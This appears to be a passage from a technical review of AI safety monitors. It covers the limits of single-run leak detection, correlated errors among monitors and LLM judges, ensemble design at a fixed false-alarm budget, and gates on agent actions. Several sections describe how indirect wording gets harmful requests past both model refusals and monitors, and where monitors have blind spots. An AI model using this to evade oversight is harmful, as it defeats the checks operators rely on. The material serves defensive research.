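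Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit for any monitor that sees only one run:

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaking runs that the monitor flags and the share of clean runs that it leaves alone. Random guessing scores 50%. TV is the total variation distance, which measures how different leaking and clean runs look. It is 0 if each possible record is as likely in a leaking run as in a clean one, and 1 if no record could come from both.

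The proof starts with the set of possible records that a monitor flags. Recall is the share of leaking runs whose records are in that set, and the false positive rate is the share of clean runs whose records are. TV is the largest difference between these two shares over all sets of records, so recall minus the false positive rate can't exceed it. Balanced accuracy is 1/2 plus half of that difference, which gives the formula.

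When TV is 0, recall equals the false positive rate at every threshold, so the ROC curve is the diagonal. A monitor with a false positive rate of 1% would catch 1% of the leaks. A better model can't change this, and neither can wider coverage, because the monitor already sees the whole run.

Xu built test cases with a known TV by assigning the user's value and the other customer's value at random from the same small pool. With TV at 0, nine language models all scored close to 50%, as the formula requires. At the other extreme, every leak gave a value of the wrong type, such as a blood type in place of an address. A program of about 20 lines caught every leak, but the nine models averaged only 60.9%. Adding one sentence to ask whether the value was of the right type raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%.

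The models in these tests are fairly old, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may well notice a blood type in an address field without a reminder, but they would still be limited to 50% when leaking and clean runs look alike.

For those cases, Xu tested what a monitor needs in order to do better. Some models saw only one run, some saw a second run with the other customer's data changed, and some saw the user's true value. Xu gave half of the conditions an explicit rule for comparing the two answers:

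| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy without the rule | Balanced accuracy with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

When the models had the rule but only one run, they had to imagine the second run. Their guess matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, while a random guess would have been right 25% of the time. They usually repeated the value they had already seen. More evidence therefore fixes this blind spot, as long as the monitor also has a clear procedure for using it.

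With a second run, the developer has to decide which differences count. When Xu told the models to compare only the information the user had requested, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that information but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the answer, and they flagged 0.9% of clean runs. When Xu told them to flag any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean runs, since a language model words its answers differently each time.

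Running a request again also requires a safe copy of the system, because an operator can't repeat a real bank transfer to see whether it would have gone differently. And the method may work for one kind of violation but not another. Xu repeated the experiment with sycophancy, in which a model's judgment shifts toward the user's stated opinion. Average accuracy with a second run and the rule was 83.9%, but GPT-4o-mini scored 50%, compared with the high nineties on data leaks.

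Xu also found a serious mistake in an earlier version of the test. In 25 of 28 comparable pairs, the leaked value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the leak. Two leading language models had missed this and approved all 40 hand-written scenarios as impossible to judge from one run. Correcting the mistake overturned three of Xu's findings. For example, models given the user's true value had appeared to reach 90% without a rule, but the corrected figure was 68.2%.

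### Cues that the monitor shares with the model

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and many also place a monitor in front of the model to catch harmful requests the model would answer. Catching a request the model would have refused adds little protection. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, therefore measured recall separately for requests the model answers and requests it refuses. The study covers monitors of single requests to a chatbot, not monitors of an agent's actions.

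Karne took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and prepared three versions of each, with the same aim but indirect, direct or blunt wording. Karne gave each version to Google's Gemma 4 31B eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

Seven monitors judged the same requests, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary requests. With the indirect wording, the results were:

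| Monitor | AUC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

The first four monitors read the text of the request, and the last three read Gemma's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. All seven did worse on the requests that Gemma answered. With direct wording, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 78% of refused requests and only 39% of answered ones, although its gap looks small here. The problem is hard to see from the AUCs. The attention probe had an AUC of 0.92 but missed 78% of the harmful requests Gemma answered.

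Wording a request indirectly does not always make it mild enough that a model should answer it. Karne tested this on 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one. For 86% of them, two independent graders both rated at least one of the answers harmful when they compared it with the original request.

Karne's explanation is that the model and the monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this on Qwen3Guard, Karne left the text of the indirect requests unchanged but shifted the monitor's internal activations by the average difference between indirect and blunt versions. The monitor then flagged 100% of the answered requests, up from 26%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. Karne ran this test on only one monitor and treats the result as consistent with the explanation, not as proof.

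Karne found that combining monitors helped less than expected from their separate recall figures, as it should if the monitors share a cue. The best single monitor let through 153 of the 344 requests. The best pair, which flagged a request if either monitor did, let through 108, but its false positive rate was 1.8%. At that rate the best single monitor let through 116, so most of the apparent gain came from accepting more false alarms. When Karne held the total false positive rate at 1%, no such pair beat the best single monitor, and all seven monitors together let through 184. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one of 21 pairs, which let through 133.

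Wider coverage can't repair this blind spot, since the monitors already read every request. The extra evidence from Gemma's activations didn't help either, because those activations change with the wording too. Retraining the monitor did help. Karne trained versions of Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests, reset each version's threshold to a 1% false positive rate on ordinary requests and tested it on requests that it had not seen:

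| Training examples | Recall on answered requests | False positives, indirect harmless requests | False positives, harmless requests with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |

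Training on the harmful requests in all three wordings nearly closed the gap, but the monitor apparently learned to treat indirect wording itself as suspicious. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings mostly corrected this. The remaining problem was false positives on harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Karne halved the false positive rate on these questions to 4.8% by adding more such examples and penalizing changes to the scores of harmless requests. However, this also reduced recall on a separate set of persuasively worded harmful requests from 36% to 23%.

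Training a monitor only to reduce false alarms can make its blind spot worse. Karne added 1,350 safe requests that resemble harmful ones to the training of the version that had learned from the original wording, a common way to reduce false alarms. Recall on answered requests fell from 42% to 4%. Most of the added requests were indirect and all were labeled "safe", so the monitor learned not to flag indirect wording.

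## Does a second monitor catch what the first one misses?

Two monitors could both miss 14.5% of unsafe actions for different reasons. The first is purely noisy, with a 14.5% chance of missing each unsafe action. The second has the blind spot for database deletions described earlier. It always misses deletions, which are 5% of unsafe actions, and has a 10% chance of missing each other unsafe action.

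Now suppose the operator runs each monitor twice on every action, with fresh random error each time, and the gate blocks the action if either reading flags it. The noisy monitor misses an action only if both readings fail, which happens 0.145² = 2.1% of the time. The monitor with the blind spot still misses every deletion, so its miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1², or about 6%. Further readings widen the gap:

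| Readings | Misses, noisy monitor | Misses, monitor with blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 5.0% |

Repeated sampling removes only noise because each reading uses the same model and the same evidence. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kamoi and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Claude found few of the real errors in other models' answers, and repeated sampling didn't help.

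An operator with a set of known unsafe actions can tell whether a monitor is noisy or has a blind spot by running it again on the actions it missed. The noisy monitor would miss 14.5% of them again, and the monitor with the blind spot would miss 41%.

The second reading also adds false alarms. If each reading has a false positive rate of 1% and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one reading flags a given safe action is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. This is slightly less than double because both readings occasionally flag the same safe action. In the example of 100,000 actions, false alarms rise from 990 to about 1,970. Blocking only when both readings flag an action would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the noisy monitor would then miss 27% of unsafe actions.

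### Why independent monitors fail together

Engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical software, such as flight control, more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that separately written versions can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never influence each other.

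Their model gives each input x a number θ(x), the share of all the versions programmers might write that would fail on it. If we pick two versions independently, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives the average of θ², which by the definition of variance is the square of the average plus the variance. For monitors, θ(x) is the chance that a reading misses unsafe action x, so:

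joint miss rate = (miss rate)² + variance of θ across unsafe actions

Every action is equally hard for the noisy monitor, so the variance is zero and the chance of two misses is just the square of the average miss rate. For the monitor with the blind spot, the variance is 0.05 × (1 − 0.145)² + 0.95 × (0.1 − 0.145)² = 0.0385. Adding 0.145² = 0.0210 gives 0.0595, the 6% found above.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60% chance. If we choose the condition at random and toss both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected from independent tosses. Neither coin affects the other, and the extra percentage point comes from the condition they share.

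A majority vote can fail far more often than it would if versions failed independently, even if no input makes most versions fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average version fails on one input in 5,000, and no input makes more than 10% of versions fail. A majority vote of five versions reduces failures about 100-fold, but would reduce them more than 100,000-fold if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee invented these numbers because they had little data on how difficulty varies in real software.

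Majority voting can also make matters worse. If 60% of versions fail on some input, a majority of three fails on it 65% of the time. Likewise, if most monitors tend to miss an action, a voting panel of them will miss it more often than its members do.

Experiments have since confirmed that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) reports that Knight and Leveson found this in programs written by people. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the test with 48 versions written by AI agents. Across a million test cases, the versions had 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

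Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both versions come from the same population. Two deliberately different monitors can do better, because one may find easy what the other finds hard. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an identity that covers any pair with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two monitors' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and negative if the monitors tend to miss different actions. For two readings by the monitor with the blind spot, ρ is 0.31.

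### Two classifiers of network traffic

Security teams sort alerts by severity and can't review all of them. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that uses disagreement between two programs to decide which cases need extra caution. The paper calls the programs agents, but they are statistical classifiers, not language models. One is a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees. The other is a nearest-neighbor method, which looks up the five most similar past records. Each rated 82,332 records of network traffic as normal, low, medium or high severity.

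The forest was wrong 19.3% of the time and the nearest-neighbor method 19.7%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%. The correlation between their errors was 0.61, although the methods work very differently. Both were trained on the same data and used the same 30 measurements of each record, so if one classified a record as harmless, the other probably did too.

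Of the combined system's 17,000 errors, 57.2% occurred where the two programs agreed, so a rule that sends only disagreements to a person would have missed them. Disagreement was still a useful signal, since the system was wrong in about 64% of the cases where the programs disagreed and about 14% of those where they agreed. But the programs agreed on 86% of all records, so most of the errors occurred there despite the lower error rate.

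McDonnell and colleagues emphasize a more alarming figure, that the two programs agreed on 90.6% of the cases rated less severe than they really were. This figure is so high partly because the system used the more severe rating when the programs disagreed, which corrected most of the underratings in those cases. A gate that blocks if either monitor flags works in much the same way. If the system had averaged the programs' outputs instead, they would have agreed on only about 41% of the underrated cases.

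They also replaced the nearest-neighbor method with a third kind of classifier, a support vector machine. On the network data, its errors were less correlated with the forest's (0.52), and the share of underrated cases fell by 0.64 percentage points. However, accuracy fell from 79% to 73%, so the new pair also overrated many more records. On hospital records, used to predict which patients would be readmitted, the same replacement raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.70 and the share of underrated cases by 3.1 percentage points. So a developer can't assume that a different method will make different errors, and has to measure them.

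### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how correlated errors are between language models that judge which of two answers is better. Three of the judges were leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 400 general pairs of answers, each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

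The three did much worse on 300 pairs from a safety dataset. Their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. A majority vote was right 68% of the time, so it was no better than a typical one of the three.

Using models from different companies didn't make the errors more independent. On the general pairs, leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. If accuracy makes errors more alike, errors from different companies' best models may be as correlated as those from a single company's models.

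Errors were much less correlated (0.07) between a leading model and a smaller open-weight model, which anyone can download. This doesn't necessarily make the smaller model a useful partner. The five small models were right only 66% of the time and made many errors that the leading models didn't. When they were added to the six leading models, the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. However, the mixed panel did best on the safety pairs, at 71.3%.

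Researchers often convert a correlation into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

For Hossain and colleagues' main panel of ten open-weight judges, with an average correlation of 0.21, this gives 3.5 effective votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found 2.2 for nine judges from seven model families. The nine judges decided whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when less than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On two other sets of items, the best single judge beat the whole panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed.

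Monitors can also all fail at once more often than the average correlation between pairs suggests. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of test questions, more than their pairwise correlations implied. The rate at which all monitors fail together matters most to an operator with many monitors, because no way of combining their verdicts can catch an unsafe action that all of them miss.

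Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) reports that four language models judging agents' behavior mostly agreed at rates above 0.85, and treats this as a sign of reliability. But in Kohli's test, unanimous verdicts were right only 91% of the time. Unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

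These studies mostly cover judgments about text and count all wrong answers, not just misses. Monitors of agents may have misses that are more or less correlated than the errors in these studies.

### Comparing designs at an equal false positive budget

Adding a second monitor that flags additional actions will nearly always reduce misses, but so will lowering the first monitor's threshold. To find out whether the second monitor is worth having, we have to compare the two designs at the same number of false alarms.

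Take the original worked example, in which the monitor misses 10% of unsafe actions at a false positive rate of 1%, and assume that its scores follow two bell curves of equal spread. We can either lower its threshold or add a second monitor with the same error rates and block if either flags. The table assumes that the two monitors' false alarms are independent:

| Design | Misses out of 1,000 | False alarms out of 99,000 |
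|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 100 | 990 |
| One monitor, lower threshold | 60 | 1,970 |
| Two monitors, independent misses | 10 | 1,970 |
| Two monitors, misses correlated at 0.21 | 29 | 1,970 |
| Two monitors, misses correlated at 0.56 | 60 | 1,970 |

At a correlation of 0.56, which Hossain and colleagues measured for their three leading models, adding a second monitor is no better than lowering the first one's threshold. The second monitor helps slightly more if the false alarms are correlated too. With a correlation of 0.56 for both kinds of error, the pair would raise about 1,420 false alarms. A single monitor with its threshold set to raise that many would miss 78 unsafe actions, 18 more than the pair.

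*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) made this kind of comparison with 24 open-weight models that looked for deliberately hidden flaws in code. Average recall over false positive rates up to 10% ranged from 3% for the weakest model to 80% for the strongest. Random scores would get 5%.

Pairing a monitor with an equally skilled one from a different model family gave no detectable benefit. Pairs from the same family had higher average recall, but by less than one percentage point, which is well within chance. Combining monitors helped weak ones much more than strong ones. When Jha chose panels for low correlation and tested them on new cases, none of the selection methods beat using the best monitor alone.

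Low correlation turned out to be a poor guide for choosing a pair of monitors. Good monitors agree partly because they catch the same flaws, so a developer who looks for disagreement may end up with weak monitors that disagree because each makes different mistakes.

Ensembles can still be worthwhile when the budget is limited. Jha describes an earlier study by Koran and colleagues, who built twelve monitors from one small model using different instructions and training. About 95% of their varied five-monitor ensembles beat a single call to a larger model at about the same cost. But a stronger single model, GPT-5.1, did about as well as the ensembles. Combining Karne's request monitors also improved results little at an equal false positive rate.

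Each of these monitors judged the same material as its partner. Jha's test also used single pieces of code, so the result may not hold for long agent runs, where different monitors could judge different material.

### When a second monitor does help

A second monitor that sees different evidence can separate cases that look identical to the first. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the runs of a simulated customer support agent. Four kinds of fault changed what the agent did but left its final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. This was no better than guessing, because it flagged the matching runs without faults just as often. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. Blocking a run if either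 judge flagged it would have caught no more of these faults than the second judge alone and added many false alarms, so here it is better to replace the first judge.

A rule-based check can catch violations that a language model judge misses, even when both read the same evidence. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compared such a judge with fixed rules that inspect the details of an agent's tool calls. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the rules found, although it could read every tool call and the grading code. When given the full logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. The rules apply an exact test every time, whereas the judge sometimes explained away the agent's behavior. The comparison doesn't show how many violations the rules missed.

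The case for different training data is more mixed. Jha's results suggest that a different model family is not enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judging model, and using one after the other helped little. Training on the kinds of cases a monitor misses is more promising, as Karne's retrained request monitor showed.

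The monitor that can't detect database deletions shows how the choice of partner affects both kinds of error. Suppose the agent's 99,000 safe actions include 100 legitimate deletions, and the operator can add a second reading, a fixed rule that flags every deletion, or both:

| Design | Missed deletions | Other misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 50 | 95 | 990 |
| Second reading | 50 | about 10 | about 1,970 |
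| Deletion rule | 0 | 95 | at most 1,090 |
| Both | 0 | about 10 | at most 2,070 |

The second reading prevents more misses than the rule, about 85 against 50, but it adds about 980 false alarms and misses every database deletion. The rule adds at most 100 false alarms, or two for each miss it prevents, compared with more than 11 for the second reading. If deleting a database does far more harm than the other unsafe actions, the rule is the better choice even though the total miss rate stays higher.

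## How do a monitor's errors change the unsafe actions that a gate lets through?

In the worked example, the rate of executed unsafe actions was the base rate multiplied by the miss rate, or 1% × 10% = 0.1%. Halving either the base rate or the miss rate would therefore halve it, as long as every action reaches the monitor and blocking doesn't change what the agent proposes next.

If the monitor misses some kinds of unsafe action more often than others, we can do this multiplication for each kind and add the results. The total is 0.145% for the monitor that can't detect database deletions. It would rise to 0.595% if a new job made unsafe deletions ten times as common.

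### From one action to a whole episode

Someone who hands a task to an agent usually wants to know whether it will do anything unsafe before it finishes. If an episode has H actions, and both unsafe actions and misses occur independently, the chance that at least one unsafe action gets through is:

1 − (1 − base rate × miss rate)^H

The chance that a fully safe episode has at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − false positive rate)^H. For a base rate of 1% and a false positive rate of 1%, the formulas give:

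| Actions in the episode | Unsafe action gets through, 10% miss rate | Unsafe action gets through, 14.5% miss rate | Safe episode interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 13.5% | 63% |
| 500 | 39% | 52% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 77% | over 99.9% |

Without a gate, 63% of the 100-action episodes would include an unsafe action. The gate cuts this to 9.5%, but cutting it to 1% would require a monitor that misses only about 1% of unsafe actions.

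Auto mode's miss rate on real overeager actions is plausibly between 9% and 30%. If 1% of proposed actions are unsafe, auto mode would let at least one unsafe action through in 9% to 26% of 100-action episodes.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because an agent that misunderstands a task may repeat the same mistake many times. Even without independence, the share of episodes in which an unsafe action gets through can't exceed the average number of unsafe actions that get through per episode, which is H × base rate × miss rate. For 100 actions, this limit is 10% at the lower miss rate and 14.5% at the higher one, only slightly above the figures in the table.

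Clustering can make the true share of episodes in which an unsafe action gets through much lower than the ceiling. If the 100,000 actions of the worked example form 1,000 episodes of 100 actions, and the 1,000 unsafe actions all fall in 100 of those episodes, ten in each, then with a 10% miss rate at least one gets through in 65% of the affected episodes. That is 6.5% of all episodes instead of 9.5%. The agent still carries out about 100 unsafe actions in total, but in fewer episodes.

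### Ten unsafe actions of one kind

When unsafe actions cluster, a noisy monitor and a monitor with a blind spot can have the same miss rate but very different outcomes. Suppose an episode contains ten unsafe actions, all of one kind, with a 5% chance that they are database deletions. As before, the noisy monitor misses 14.5% of unsafe actions of every kind, while the monitor with the blind spot misses every deletion and 10% of the rest.

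| Result in an episode with ten unsafe actions | Noisy monitor | Monitor with blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that get through | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| At least one gets through | 79% | 67% |
| Five or more get through | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| All ten get through | about 1 in 240 million | 5% |

The monitor with the blind spot keeps more episodes completely safe. If one unsafe action does all the damage, as when an agent publishes a password, this monitor is better. If ten deletions do far more than ten times the harm of one, because the last destroys the only remaining backup, the noisy monitor is much better. Both monitors have the same miss rate and the same executed unsafe-action rate, so neither rate is enough to choose between them.

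### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

These calculations treat all unsafe actions as equally harmful, and they leave out the harmless work that the gate stops. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that can take both into account. An evaluator first gives each outcome a safety score and a mission score, which reflects how much of its job the system gets done. The measures are then differences between averages:

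- Safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it.
- Residual hazard = safety if the system made no errors − safety with the monitor.
- Availability cost = mission score without the monitor − mission score with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard that would exist without a monitor. In the simplest scoring, each unsafe action that goes ahead costs one point of safety, and each safe action that the gate blocks costs one point of mission score. Then:

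- Safety gain = base rate × recall.
- Residual hazard = base rate × miss rate, the same as the executed unsafe-action rate.
- Availability cost = (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

For the worked example, these are 0.9%, 0.1% and 0.99% of all actions.

A monitor can have a positive safety gain without distinguishing safe outputs from unsafe ones. Guerin and colleagues tested two monitors on an image classifier that was wrong about 32% of the time. One had a safety gain of 0.074 and an availability cost of 0.154. Dividing these by the shares of wrong and right classifications, respectively, shows that it rejected 23% of each, so rejecting 23% of images at random would have worked just as well.

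Scoring what happens to the whole system can change the picture completely. In a driving simulator, Guerin and colleagues gave a car a pedestrian detector and a monitor that stopped the car when the camera image or the detections looked wrong. They ran the same scene 53 times with various image faults, such as smoke and sun flare, and scored the monitor in two ways:

| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
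|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and had few drawbacks by that measure. In driving, however, it prevented only half of the collisions and cut the car's availability by 80%. The car never restarted after an emergency stop, so one false alarm ended the drive. A car that could restart would lose less driving time, but a coding agent has the same problem if its gate ends the session after an alarm.

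False alarms can also make a system less safe. In another of the experiments, a drone that had lost its position had to choose a landing place, and a monitor could reject candidates. If the monitor rejected them all, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged only on whether it rejected dangerous candidates, but about a third when judged on where the drone would have come down. On some images it made the outcome less safe, because it rejected a good landing place and left the drone with a worse one.

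### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used the same three measures to test monitors for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the model had not seen in training. Of these images, 20.2% counted as dangerous because the model missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there or located it too inaccurately.

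The three monitors checked for different warning signs. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the limits for a normal approach. The second compared four properties of the image, such as brightness and saturation, with their usual range in the training images. The third compared the model's internal activations with those from correct detections during training.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Recall | False positive rate |
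|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aircraft position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19% |
| Model activations | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 39% |

The safety gains and availability costs are shares of all images, and the recall and false positive rates are calculated from these shares by division. Dario and colleagues emphasize that the monitors complement each other, since their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. They conclude that the availability cost is still too high for safety-critical use.

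Only the activation monitor clearly separated dangerous images from safe ones. The position and image monitors rejected dangerous images only slightly more often than safe ones, and with samples of this size the differences could be due to chance. Two gates that block different images at random would also complement each other, so complementarity alone doesn't show that the monitors detect danger.

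Half of the dangerous images got past all three monitors, and the monitors rejected so many safe images that the accepted ones were not much safer. The system accepted 59% of all images, and the model was wrong on 17.7% of those, compared with 20.2% before monitoring. The activation monitor alone would have lowered the error rate to 18.1%, with about a fifth of the loss of availability. Residual hazard is a share of all images, so it falls whenever a gate accepts fewer of them, even if the accepted ones are no more reliable.

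Dario and colleagues then added blur, fog, noise and brightness changes to the images. At the lightest noise level, the image monitor cut residual hazard from 31.9% to zero, but only by rejecting 99.8% of all images. They argue that this is acceptable if such images are rare, which may be true if the pilot can take over.

The activation monitor did badly on noisy images. At the heaviest noise level, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor rejected only 6% of the dangerous ones but 46% of the safe ones. This is probably because the monitor examines the activations behind each runway the model detects. When noise hides the runway and the model detects nothing, the monitor has nothing to examine, much like the check in Seaquest that never ran once the submarine stopped reaching divers.

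### What happened when researchers added noise to a monitor

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* uses simulated noise to show more directly how a monitor's errors affect the system it protects. The system was an image classifier for tissue samples from several hospitals, and differences between the hospitals' images made it less accurate. Monitors checked for signs that the images had changed, such as how uncertain the classifier was. A controller used their readings to choose between doing nothing, adjusting the classifier, requesting correct labels, retraining the classifier and going back to an earlier version.

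A separate safety check limited the harm a wrong reading could do. It took a random sample of recent cases, obtained their correct labels after a delay, and added a margin for sampling error to the measured error rate. If the total exceeded 20%, the system stopped making automatic predictions, passed cases to a fallback such as human review, and scheduled repairs. The monitors could influence how many labels the controller requested, but they could not override the check.

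The researchers added increasing amounts of noise to the monitors' readings:

| Noise level | Violations | False-intervention rate | Detection delay | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 20 | 62 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.12 | 21 | 64 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.15 | 22 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.18 | 24 | 78 |

A violation is a time step at which the deployed system's error rate was above the 20% limit. The false-intervention rate is the share of time steps on which the controller intervened even though the error rate was within the limit. Detection delay is the number of steps from a change in the images to the first alarm, and recovery time is the number of steps until the error rate is back within the limit.

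Noise mostly caused unnecessary interventions. The false-intervention rate nearly doubled, while violations rose only from 0 to 2. This fits the earlier finding that noise tends to create more false alarms than misses when most cases are safe. The paper credits the safety check with keeping violations low. Without added noise, a controller that lacked the check had seven violations on the same data, so the check probably helped. But the researchers didn't test a noisy monitor without the check, so we can't tell how much the check reduced the effect of noise on violations.

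The numbers themselves also have problems. By the paper's definitions, a recovery time of 62 steps means that the error rate was above the limit for 62 steps, which should count as 62 violations, yet the table reports none. One of the two must have been counted differently, perhaps by leaving out the steps when the fallback was active. The safety margin is also puzzling, because the controller requested at most 64 labels at a time, and with 64 labels the published formula gives a margin of at least 31 percentage points. The total would then exceed the 20% limit even if the classifier had made no mistakes, so the check could pass only by pooling labels from many steps. Given these problems and the undefined units of noise, only the direction of the changes is informative.

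### Shields that allow for misread sensors

A shield is a gate that works out in advance which actions are safe in each situation and permits only those. Most shields assume that the system's estimate of its situation is correct. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies what to do when it isn't. The paper's main example, TaxiNet, is an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images.

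They first proved a limit for shields that do know the true situation. Suppose the shield permits an action only if the chance of later reaching an unsafe state is at most λ, assuming the best possible decisions from then on. Over n steps, the chance of reaching an unsafe state is then at most:

1 − (1 − λ)^n

This has the same form as the episode formula, but it doesn't require the steps to be independent, because λ applies in every state the aircraft can reach. By the same reasoning, if a monitor's chance of letting an unsafe action through is at most 0.1% at every step, whatever has happened so far, then the chance of at least one getting through in 100 steps is at most 9.5%. An average rate of 0.1% isn't enough for this argument. Small differences in λ also have a large effect over long runs. With λ at 1%, the limit over 100 steps is 63%.

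To allow for misread images, Scarbro and colleagues made the network report a set of possible positions that includes the true one with a given probability. The shield permits an action only if it is safe for every position in the set. If the aircraft may be near the left edge or in the center, the shield can forbid a left turn and still permit a right turn. If the set includes positions near both edges, the shield may have to forbid both turns, and if going straight is also unsafe for some position in the set, no action remains.

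Scarbro and colleagues call this a stuck state. A run can end in three ways: the aircraft reaches its goal, fails by entering an unsafe state, or gets stuck. A shield that forbids everything would never fail, so a low failure rate is meaningless unless we also know how many runs got stuck. The proof above assumes that the system never gets stuck, so it doesn't cover those runs. Scarbro and colleagues suggest handing control to a person at that point, as Claude Code's auto mode does after too many blocked actions. This works on a taxiway, where the aircraft can wait, but not for the drone that has to land somewhere.

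In the taxiing study, the proposed shield made unsafe states less likely than shields that treat the camera's output as correct. But its error rate for positions comes from a set of test images, and an aircraft with a shield may be in some positions more often than they appear in those images. If the network is worse at recognizing those positions, the true error rate will be higher than the estimate.

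*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating separate error rates for each true position. These rates don't depend on how often the aircraft visits a position, just as a separate miss rate for deletions doesn't depend on how many deletions an agent attempts. Each estimate is a range, which is wider if there are fewer test images. For each position, the shield tracks every probability of the aircraft being there that is consistent with these ranges, and it permits an action only if the action is safe enough in the worst case.

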